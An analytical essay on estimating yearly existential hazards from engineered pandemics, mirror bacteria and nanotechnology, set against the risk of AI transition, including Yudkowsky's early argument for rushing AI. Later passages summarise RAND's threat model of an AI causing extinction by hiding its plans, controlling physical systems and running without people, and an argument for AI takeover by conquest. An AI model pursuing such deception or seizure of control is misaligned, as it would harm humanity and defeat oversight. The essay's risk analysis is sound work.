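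The attack rate also looks too high. The calculation assumes that each year's attack kills at least one person, but the record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would divide the figure for terrorism by about 40.

The authors are more concerned that their figures are too low. They expect most future danger to come from technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which records of past attacks can't capture. They still don't claim that their figures are a lower limit, since better vaccines and earlier detection could reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude. The models roughly estimate the danger if the future resembles the past, which almost nobody in this debate expects.

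### From a century to a single year

The break-even formula needs a yearly hazard. If the risk is the same every year, humanity survives *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the published risk for the whole period, gives:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over 100 years gives a yearly risk *h* of 0.034%, or about 1 in 2,950. Simple division gives 0.033%, which is close enough for any figure this small. The length of the period matters more, because the 2008 survey covered about 92 years and the 2022 tournament about 78.

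| Estimate | Published figure | Yearly hazard if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 30 over 100 years | 0.034% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, survey median | 2% by 2100 | 0.022% |
| Tournament specialists | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.00013% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, attacks and wars | yearly | 0.00005% to 0.00014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | yearly | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% |

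The risk almost certainly varies from year to year, though. Only the risk during the years of a delay counts against that delay, and it could be higher or lower than average. The number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen will probably grow as the techniques become cheaper and easier. A war between great powers, or the collapse of the treaty that bans biological weapons, could raise the risk suddenly. Defences should also improve, but perhaps later than the means of attack.

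If Ord's total is right but the yearly risk starts at zero and climbs steadily, it would be about 0.007% in the tenth year, 0.034% in the fiftieth and 0.068% in the hundredth. If instead nine-tenths of the total risk falls in one decade, after which defences catch up, the yearly risk would be about 0.3% in that decade and 0.004% outside it.

Even so, a hazard of 1% a year would add up to Ord's entire 1 in 30 in less than three and a half years. Anyone who thinks the pandemic hazard is that high must therefore think either that the peak will be very short or that Ord's estimate, already the highest in the table, is far too low.

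Expectations about AI can also distort the conversion. The tournament's organisers asked for the chance of extinction with everything taken into account, so some participants may have allowed for a superintelligence that protects everyone. Someone who gives a 1% risk by 2100 but expects a superintelligence to end the danger in 2045 is assigning the whole 1% to the 23 years before it arrives. That makes the hazard 0.044% a year, more than three times the figure in the table. The formula needs this higher rate for the years before superintelligence.

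### Thorstad's case that the estimates are too high

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord has given no good reason for a number like 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he examines what each argument in Ord's book contributes to the estimate.

He grants that pathogens escape from laboratories by accident and that some could start a pandemic. But a pandemic on the scale of 1918 is not an existential catastrophe, and the worst outcome modelled in the US government's thousand-page report on the riskiest research was 80 million deaths.

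Thorstad thinks Ord describes the frightening scale of the Soviet bioweapons programme but leaves out evidence that it was ineffective. The programme employed some 9,000 scientists and stockpiled tons of smallpox and plague, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a humanity-threatening pathogen as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at chosen targets, unlike a pathogen.

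Ord's main example of terrorists and cults is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that killed people with nerve gas and tried to weaponise anthrax. Ord writes that the group wanted to destroy humanity, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie agree, but Thorstad says the research contradicts them. Even if they are right about the motive, the group failed with anthrax, and Ord still needs to show that such people will soon have the means to destroy humanity.

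Most imaginable events have a minute chance of ending humanity, so Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who puts the risk at several percent, and that such a figure needs detailed evidence. He adds that most experts are sceptical, citing researchers who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill huge numbers of people. Even the power-law estimate, which he thinks is poorly supported, is more than 200 times lower than Ord's.

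Thorstad wrote that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of Covid would include an existential catastrophe. A reader commented under his essay that the relevant comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than Covid. The Soviet example has the same weakness, because it shows what a state could do with the science of the 1980s, whereas Ord's estimate covers a state in 2085. There can't be direct evidence about the biology of 2085 yet, so its absence is only weak evidence against Ord's estimate.

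Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment would also be better by 2085. He expected the risk to rise on balance, but still found Ord's 3% estimate ad hoc and opaque.

Thorstad's claim about expert opinion is weaker than he makes it sound. A forum reader who admires his work objected that his evidence for it was one group of health researchers, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other paper. The tournament's biorisk specialists put the risk of extinction at 1%, which does not suggest deep scepticism, but they were a tiny sample, chosen partly for their interest in the subject. Nobody in this exchange had a proper survey of the field.

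Secrecy makes the dispute harder to resolve. Thorstad complains that effective altruists won't tell him exactly what the threat is, and some of them decline because they fear a detailed answer would help an attacker. That is a reasonable concern, but it means others can't check the argument, so readers can't give it as much weight as they could give a published one.

Thorstad shows that the public case for 1 in 30 is thin, but that doesn't establish a low number. Someone who has to decide about AI needs a value for *h* now, and the reasonable course is to give each estimate some weight. A small chance that the danger is high then greatly raises the average, which is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty here shouldn't reassure us. If Ord's yearly figure has a 10% chance of being right and the superforecasters' figure has a 90% chance, the average is 0.0035%, about 27 times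 the superforecasters' figure. A reader whom Thorstad has fully persuaded might give Ord's figure a weight of only 0.1%, and then Ord's figure would hardly matter.

### Mirror life

Most of these estimates are too old to reflect one possible danger, mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror life would be made of the opposite set. Nobody had created a mirror organism by December 2024, when a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to make them.

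The possibility of mirror bacteria is a reason to raise estimates, because it weakens some of the usual grounds for thinking that no disease could kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several of those grounds, including rare genetic resistance and the tendency of deadlier natural pathogens to spread less easily. Those arguments are based on diseases that evolved alongside their hosts, and mirror bacteria would have no such history.

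*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the warning about mirror life is specifically about bacteria that feed on organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, since a virus needs to use its host's cells and ordinary cells have the wrong handedness. The response also observes that people who seem to disagree about a risk may really disagree about policy. In 2019, for example, some people were alarmed because dangerous AGI might be only a decade away, while others were relaxed because it was probably a decade or more away. Something similar could easily happen with mirror bacteria.

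The yearly risk from mirror bacteria depends on when someone could first make them. Suppose they add one percentage point to the risk over the next hundred years, but nobody could make them for the first 30. They would then add nothing to the risk from each year that superintelligence is delayed during those 30 years, and about 0.014 percentage points for each year of delay after that. The added risk also depends partly on what laboratories choose to do, since mirror organisms will not evolve from ordinary bacteria and would pose no danger if no laboratory built one.

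### Keeping AI out of the background hazard

The background hazard leaves out advanced AI, but recent estimates of biological risk often include AI's contribution. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

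Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. These specialists might therefore give a present-day estimate closer to the higher figure, unless safeguards hold the risk down. The median was 1.25% for a related scenario in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make a virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

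If someone argues that humanity needs superintelligence quickly because the yearly risk of such an epidemic is 1.5%, four-fifths of the risk they cite comes from AI. The remaining 0.3% also includes some influence from AI, since participants were forecasting a real year in which they expected some AI to exist.

These are also forecasts of epidemics, and most epidemics with 100,000 deaths would not come close to causing extinction. If such epidemics occur at a rate of 0.3% a year, about one in nine would have to be an existential catastrophe to produce Ord's existential hazard of 0.034% a year, and about one in 2,300 to produce the superforecasters' hazard.

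*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to model attackers who act alone. The estimated yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gives substantially more science graduates the necessary skills and also helps them plan. In the paper's model, this adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which works out to roughly 1.4 million for each additional epidemic. An epidemic of that size would be a disaster, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive it.

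Some of the risk that AI adds belongs in *h*, because models that people already have will keep helping attackers whether superintelligence arrives next year or the year after. Faster development would bring help from future models sooner, so the risk from that help counts against faster development instead.

The risk of a misaligned superintelligence releasing a pathogen belongs only in the AI transition risk, *r*. If the tournament's specialists included this risk when they put extinction by an engineered pathogen at 1%, then part of their estimate is a risk of building superintelligence, and that part should not count as a reason to build it sooner.

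## Recoverable catastrophes and permanent losses

A pandemic that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in human history, but about seven billion people would survive. An AI that permanently took control of the world might kill far fewer people at first, but humanity would never again decide its own future. Treating the two as equal losses because both are catastrophes would greatly overstate the case for faster AI.

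The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people, which would be nearly a billion deaths today. Europe's population recovered within two centuries, according to the video channel A Happier World's summary of a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. That delay is short if humanity has many thousands of years ahead, though it is long for the people who live through it. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarises the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of even 99% of the people alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. Someone who counts only present lives would see much less difference between the two.

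### Multiplying by the chance of no recovery

When the goal is to protect the long-term future, a catastrophe counts towards the background hazard, *h*, only to the extent that humanity might never recover from it:

contribution to *h* = yearly chance of the catastrophe × chance that humanity never recovers

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 1% chance of being permanent if it happens. It then contributes 0.01% a year to *h*. Out of 10,000 worlds exposed to this risk for a year, about 100 would suffer the catastrophe, and about one of those would never recover.

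The table keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and varies the chance that the loss is permanent. Waiting would be better if the yearly safety gain exceeded the figure in the last column. This assumes that there are no other background dangers, that AI transition risk is 10%, and that superintelligence would give full protection.

| Chance that the catastrophe is permanent | Contribution to *h* | Waiting is better if AI risk falls each year by more than |
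|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% a year | 0.0009 points |
| 1% | 0.01% a year | 0.009 points |
| 10% | 0.1% a year | 0.09 points |
| 100% | 1% a year | 0.9 points |

Someone who skips the adjustment is using the bottom row. In the second row, even very slow progress in AI safety justifies waiting.

The chance that a catastrophe is permanent is an average over disasters of very different sizes, and the rarest ones can account for most of it. Suppose 99 in 100 catastrophic pandemics kill less than half of humanity and have a 0.1% chance of being permanent, while the remaining one kills 99.99% and has a 25% chance. The average is then about 0.35%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the rare case. So past recoveries from ordinary disasters are weak evidence that humanity would recover from the rare, extreme ones, which matter most here.

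Some published figures already include this adjustment, and applying it again would make the danger look far too small. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains that Ord counts a collapse only if civilisation never recovers, so his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics already includes it. The forecasting tournament's extinction figures don't need the adjustment either, but they leave out permanent collapses with survivors.

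Forecasts of death tolls do need the adjustment. The median estimate in the 2008 Oxford survey was a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, or about 0.11% a year. With a 1% chance of permanence, that contributes only 0.0011% a year to *h*. But the survey's median estimate for extinction was 2%, which crudely implies that one in five of these pandemics would kill everyone. That is 20 times the 1% in the example, which is a reason to examine what would happen to the survivors.

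### How many survivors are enough

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez tried to work out whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power and government, failing together for more than six months. She considered three cases.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
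|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe does no other damage.

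The threshold is so low partly because rebuilding a population takes few people. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would have more inherited disease but would not be certain to die out. She points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Rodriguez expects survivors to live at first on leftover supplies, including food in shops and warehouses, medicines, tools and fuel. If billions of people survived, these supplies would last between several months and a year, and she expects violent competition for them. If hundreds of millions or fewer survived, the supplies might last up to a decade or more, which would give people time to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she thinks more than 50 million of them would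 have the skills and supplies to carry on without any global system. A pandemic would also leave existing supplies intact, so the more people it killed, the more there would be for each survivor.

Well-equipped groups have also starved. The Franklin Expedition, more than 100 explorers stranded in the Arctic, slowly died out because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez answers that survivors of a collapse would have books. She searched a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that several such expeditions had lacked and found almost all of it, or a close substitute. But reading how to hunt seals is far from being able to do it, so the farmers are probably better evidence than the handbook.

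In her most striking argument, she supposes that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is then 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%. But it is hard to believe that a group of a million people would have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors.

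This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if their fates are linked. That assumption is weaker for engineered pandemics than for most other disasters, because a pathogen that persisted in wild animals could threaten every group at once, while drought in one region doesn't cause drought everywhere. If there were a 5% chance of a shared threat that nobody could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Fear of infection could also keep small groups apart for so long that each becomes too small to last, which Rodriguez names as one of her main uncertainties.

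She calls her work a first step, and says she spent 5 to 10 hours on the question of surviving without modern systems and one or two on the question of conflict. Her conclusion that hundreds of millions of survivors would be enough has a very wide margin for error. The figure for where the odds pass 50% is much less well supported.

### Rebuilding an industrial world

Humanity could survive a catastrophe without ever recovering from it. Rodriguez deliberately left out centuries of stagnation and the possibility of a second disaster. If humanity remained a few million farmers until something wiped it out, it would have lost nearly all of its future.

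MacAskill's chapter considers a disaster that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as numerous as humanity was in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to use or take apart and copy, and libraries to learn from. Some would probably be engineers and chemists. A Happier World concludes from this that they would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries to return to today's level.

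The historical evidence for recovery is encouraging, but the past disasters aren't very similar to the one considered here. After the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima, some trains were running within days, and the population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan around it. Rome, which lost its empire as well as its people, didn't pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, so nobody has seen a recovery from anything like a 99% loss.

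A lack of accessible coal could be the main obstacle to recovery. Renewable energy may be too hard to recreate at first, so survivors would probably need coal, and people are quickly using up the deposits that are easiest to reach. According to A Happier World, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without those deposits. The chance of recovery therefore falls with each decade of mining before the disaster.

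A slow recovery also leaves more time for something else to go wrong. If rebuilding takes 300 years and the survivors face a 0.01% chance of extinction each year, about 3% of recoveries will fail for that reason alone. That is three times the total chance that the catastrophe is permanent in the 1% example.

Haydn Belfield reviewed these questions in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he summarised the chapter as saying that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but nobody can rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world, because they could be much worse for later progress than today's. A world that rebuilt its industry under a permanent tyranny would also count as a permanent loss.

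This work supports putting the chance of permanent loss at perhaps 1% or less if hundreds of millions of people survive a disaster, but it doesn't support an estimate that low if only 100,000 survive.

### Whether an attacker could prevent recovery

Past epidemics were not designed to kill everyone. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, and their findings on pathogens partly apply to human attackers. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But his team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone.

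The hard part would be reaching communities that isolated themselves, as some surely would once they saw what was happening. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need to infect these people or kill them some other way, and would have to keep working after society had collapsed. A human group would find this much harder because its members could catch the disease and would depend on the same failing supplies as everyone else. So the attacker best placed to turn a pandemic into a permanent loss is a misaligned superintelligence that doesn't need people, and that risk counts towards *r*, not *h*.

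Repeated releases could have some of the same effect. If each of three pathogens killed 99% of the people still alive, the first would leave 80 million, the second 800,000 and the third 8,000, the lower end of the range where Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. The third release would be much harder than the first, though, because the remaining people would be scattered and would rarely travel. An attacker could avoid that problem by releasing all three at the start, but would then have to make three extraordinary pathogens before anyone noticed.

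Damage to the living world could make recovery harder still, because Rodriguez's survivors depend on farming or fishing once the old supplies run out. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* examines three ways that ecological damage might end humanity: the failure of life-support systems, a cascading collapse, and the exhaustion of some critical resource. It concludes that the danger is essentially a non-issue, partly because people could probably survive the loss of half of all life. That conclusion covers the damage people already do through pollution and land use, not an organism that spreads by itself through crops and wild plants, as some scientists fear mirror bacteria might. Such an organism might never go away, whereas survivors in Rodriguez's cases of severe cooling have to manage without normal farming for a decade at most.

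Most pandemics are therefore recoverable, but nothing inherent to pandemics guarantees this. A deliberate attempt at extinction is probably much more likely to cause permanent loss than a laboratory accident is, so anyone using a single figure for both should say which kind of event accounts for most of it.

### Whether people could recover from an AI failure

Many AI failures would be reversible. A system that stole money or shut down a power grid but couldn't defend itself would do harm until people switched it off. Even those failures may become harder to contain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time people have to respond.

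Published estimates of "AI catastrophe" may include failures that people can undo, which *r* excludes. Removing these failures from the estimates has the same effect on the formula as assuming that failure preserves part of humanity's future. With McAleese's numbers, the break-even hazard falls from 2% a year to 1.6% if nine in ten failures are permanent, and to 0.67% if half are. Treating half of AI failures as recoverable therefore cuts the break-even hazard to a third, while treating 99 in 100 pandemics as recoverable cuts their contribution to *h* to a hundredth. The adjustment favours caution about AI unless people think most failures of superintelligence would be reversible.

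Vermeer's team at RAND found extinction very hard to bring about, which might seem to support that more hopeful view. The world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads probably couldn't cause it. People are too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could, which is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

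Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running without human support. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

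The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with AI takeover, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study uses the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over what it did next. The group also objects that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

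The first objection is strong for anyone estimating *r*, because permanently losing control is an existential catastrophe even if nobody else dies. RAND's findings are evidence against immediate extinction, but not against permanent control. In the Dutch example, however, the occupation ended after five years, largely because undefeated armies came from elsewhere. An AI that controlled the whole world would leave no such armies, though one that controlled a single country or company might.

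The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative, and one reader complained that it offers no concrete plan an AI could follow. The complaint is fair, but it applies less to a superintelligence than to today's systems. An AI far more capable than the best humans at science and persuasion would probably already meet two or three of Vermeer's four conditions, and the open question would be its goals.

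People who warn about AI often speak only of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, of Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes it. These figures don't need to be reduced to account for recovery, because extinction is permanent. They may understate the risk of permanent loss, since they leave out an AI takeover that people survive.

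### When the survivors build AI

The survivors of a disaster would probably go on to build superintelligence, and the disaster could change how well they did it. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it treats a world that recovers the same as one that never had a disaster.

A recoverable catastrophe might leave the survivors worse at managing the risks of AI. A poorer world would have less to spend on safety research, and states that blamed one another for a plague would be less willing to agree on limits. Chips and published methods would survive a pandemic, so AI development might restart before states trusted one another again. In a forum discussion called *Irrecoverable collapse*, one participant worries that a collapse could lead to global totalitarianism later, or to worse values ending up in AI. Another replies that a world government needs advanced technology, so the world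 would already have recovered a long way by then. That is true, but the danger remains because superintelligence would also need advanced technology.

The disaster might also delay AI and leave more time to make it safe. This helps only if safety research continues, and researchers who had to spend ten years growing food would make little progress. The delay would be more useful if the disaster stopped the construction of large data centres but spared universities. Shared danger could also bring people together. Rodriguez notes that sociologists usually find cooperation after disasters, though she doubts it would survive a collapse in which nobody expected help. That research is about neighbours and towns, so it is weak evidence about how rival governments would behave.

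Small changes in AI risk can outweigh a catastrophe's direct risk of permanent loss. In the earlier example, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 1% chance of being permanent if it does. If AI risk is otherwise 10%, 90 of 100 worlds that escape the catastrophe would do well. If it strikes 100 worlds, one never recovers, and the outcome for the other 99 depends on how they handle AI.

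| AI transition risk after recovery | Worlds that do well, out of 100 struck | Total contribution to *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 91.1 | −0.012% a year |
| 9% | 90.1 | −0.001% a year |
| 10% | 89.1 | 0.01% a year |
| 12% | 87.1 | 0.032% a year |
| 20% | 79.2 | 0.12% a year |

If the disaster adds two points to AI risk, its contribution to *h* roughly triples. If it removes one point, the contribution disappears. If it removes two, the disaster slightly improves humanity's long-term prospects, even though it kills perhaps a billion people.

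Nobody has good evidence for any particular row. The harmful effects seem more likely than the helpful ones, because a damaged world loses researchers and trust at once, while the extra time helps only if research continues. A cautious estimate might therefore put the contribution to *h* at several times the direct figure. Even the 20% row, where the disaster doubles the risk from AI, gives 0.12% a year, about an eighth of the figure from treating every such catastrophe as permanent.

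## Whether nanotechnology belongs in the sum

Around 2000, the main argument for building AI quickly concerned nanotechnology. Laboratories can already modify pathogens, but nobody has built the machines this argument was about. A technology that doesn't exist adds to the background hazard, *h*, only through the chance that it arrives before AI does. How much nanotechnology adds therefore depends as much on when it would arrive as on how dangerous it would be.

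### What Drexler proposed

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ordinary chemistry relies on chance collisions among enormous numbers of molecules. Drexler proposed tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, building a product bond by bond to an exact design. Living cells already do something similar when a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules one at a time in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler's machines would work with stiffer materials, such as diamond, and together make objects of ordinary size.

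Most of today's nanotechnology is much less precise. Manufacturers make fine powders, coatings and computer chips with features a few nanometres wide, but they don't choose the position of every atom. In 2013 Drexler and Dennis Pamlin divided the field into four levels, from chemical synthesis at the bottom to fast atomically precise manufacturing at the top. Analysts have described military uses for the lower levels but haven't treated them as a threat to humanity's survival, so only the top level is a candidate for *h*.

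Researchers can move single atoms with a scanning probe microscope, and in 1989 a team at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. But building this way is slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million of them a second would need 1.6 billion years to build one gram. A trillion such machines would need about 14 hours. Nobody could assemble a trillion machines by hand, but if each machine could help to make another, 40 doublings would turn one into a trillion. Both the proposal to manufacture things atom by atom and the fear of it depend on this kind of growth.

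### Runaway replicators and arms races

The best-known danger is an accident often called grey goo. A small machine that could copy itself using the materials around it might escape, and the copies might consume plants, animals and soil faster than anyone could destroy the machines.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler answered this fear in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". A runaway replicator would have to move around, process natural materials, find its own energy and carry complete instructions for copying itself. A factory needs none of these abilities, because its machinery can stay fixed in place, run on purified chemicals and an outside power supply, and take instructions from a separate computer. One factory could still make the parts for another, so output could double repeatedly without any component that could survive in the wild. Such machinery also would not evolve by small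 mutations, as living things do.

Grey goo would therefore require somebody to design a replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and bring little benefit, and they wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more concerned about weapons, which would be easier to build and would attract more money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known mainly for his warnings about AI, explained why such weapons might be destabilising in a message he wrote in January 1999, when he was 19. He expected them to be more destructive than nuclear weapons, to need less visible preparation, to give a greater advantage to whoever struck first, and to offer more to gain from their use. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side has a rough idea of what the other owns and expects to be able to hit back. A state that could multiply its arsenal within weeks, in an ordinary-looking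 building, might hope to win outright. Its rivals might attack with their existing nuclear weapons before it could do so.

A nuclear war over nanotechnology would be a different kind of loss from a war fought with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, thought one would probably set humanity back ten to fifty years without wiping it out, and that the survivors would then face the same race again. Most of the danger from such a war is therefore of a setback humanity could recover from, which adds little to *h*.

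The arms-race argument also depends on somebody getting far ahead. Billy Brown, who debated Yudkowsky on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts in late 1998, doubted that anyone would. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler (Drexler's term for a general-purpose building machine) would have more components than a space shuttle, so he expected progress in small steps, with no group ever far ahead of the others. If he was right, states would have time to build defences and negotiate limits, as they have with other weapons, though that wouldn't make the technology safe. The Foresight Institute's *nanotech and ai* points out that the politics of nuclear power produced huge arsenals but little cheap clean energy, and warns that the world could likewise end up with nanotechnological weapons and no useful factories.

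### Yudkowsky's case for haste

In late 1998, somebody on the list asked Yudkowsky why he was in such a hurry to build AI, and he answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." At the time he expected grey goo within a few years of 2000. By November 1999 he worried instead about what he called nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnology. He thought any half-sane designer could avoid grey goo, but histories of the two world wars had convinced him that states would develop nanotechnological weapons and then use them.

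Yudkowsky's best-known numbers come from a March 1999 message, which survives in the reply of a participant called den Otter. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The 30% was the chance of surviving every danger, including AI, so it doesn't mean he put the risk from nanotechnology alone at 70%. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, added a range of dates for nanotechnology itself. The dates for AI refer to a system able to improve itself until it surpasses people.

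| Source | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Message of March 1999 | Most realistic date 2020; his own project 2006 at the earliest | War before 2015; 2003 at the earliest |
| *The Plan to Singularity* | 2020 at the current rate; target 2005 to 2010 | 65% chance of arrival in 2007–2015 and 95% in 2002–2020; even odds by 2012, later revised to 2010 or earlier |

The plan also contains percentages for nanowar, such as 30%, but they only illustrate how to compare two courses of action.

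On these dates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI unless somebody intervened. Yudkowsky didn't think he could slow nanotechnology down, because if he discouraged the researchers he knew, worse people would do the work. He therefore proposed to speed up AI by at least a decade, with open-source software, a new industry to improve it and a non-profit institute to finish developing AI.

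He also thought defences would come too late, if at all. In August 1999, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, he guessed that military replicators would appear three months after the first assembler, shields against accidental grey goo after a year, and a working lunar colony, which might have let some people escape, after two years. He guessed that shields against military replicators would never appear.

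Den Otter objected to Yudkowsky that superintelligence was a greater danger than nanotechnology. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", while a superintelligence would be beyond anyone's control, so a rational person would do almost anything to delay it. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a superintelligence might be kind, whereas a swarm of replicators certainly wouldn't be. He concluded that people should build AI as fast as possible "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

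This conclusion follows from his inputs. Suppose nanowar did account for a 70% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the 16 years to 2015. The background hazard would then have been about 7% a year. With an AI transition risk of 50% and full protection, waiting would have made sense only if each year of safety work cut the AI risk by roughly four percentage points. Hardly anybody was doing such work in 1999, so a cut that large was out of reach. If the hazard had been that high, haste would have been better even with a very dangerous AI.

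In a message from early 2001, Yudkowsky expressed humanity's chance of survival as the product of three probabilities: that AI came first, that a friendly AI was possible, and that the first group to build AI made it friendly. He included no term for surviving nanotechnology, because he saw no way its development could end except in a short war.

The formula also obscures the risk of hurrying. Suppose that friendly AI is certainly possible, and that hurrying raises the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology from 40% to 60% but lowers the chance that its makers get it right from 50% to 30%. The chance of survival then falls from 20% to 18%. If humanity also has a 50% chance of surviving nanotechnology and then building AI with the same odds of success, the chance of survival is 35% without hurrying and 24% with it. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for haste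 depended on assuming that nanotechnology would be fatal.

### What happened, and what he wrote later

No nanowar had happened by the end of 2015, and nobody had built an assembler. AI of the kind Yudkowsky meant didn't arrive in 2020 either. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) describes two more forecasts from the same period. Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2001 he apparently believed his own small team would produce a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

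Garfinkel cites these forecasts as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views too confidently. He admits that he picked unflattering examples, and stresses that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. One reader replied that this was like criticising somebody's old school essays. The objection has some force as a defence of Yudkowsky, who has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. It matters less here, because the episode is useful mainly for testing the argument for haste.

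Because the technology never arrived, his dates can be tested, but not whether it would have led to war. Both dates were too early. Equal delays would have left the order of the two technologies unchanged, but AI has made enormous progress since then while the assembler remains a proposal, so the order he feared now looks much less likely.

The episode also shows how much harm a wrong hazard estimate could have done. Yudkowsky later decided that his early plans had badly underestimated how hard and how important it was to align an AI with human interests, and by 2022 he thought a misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. The weapon he was trying to escape still doesn't exist, and if his later view is right, success in 2008 would probably have been an existential catastrophe.

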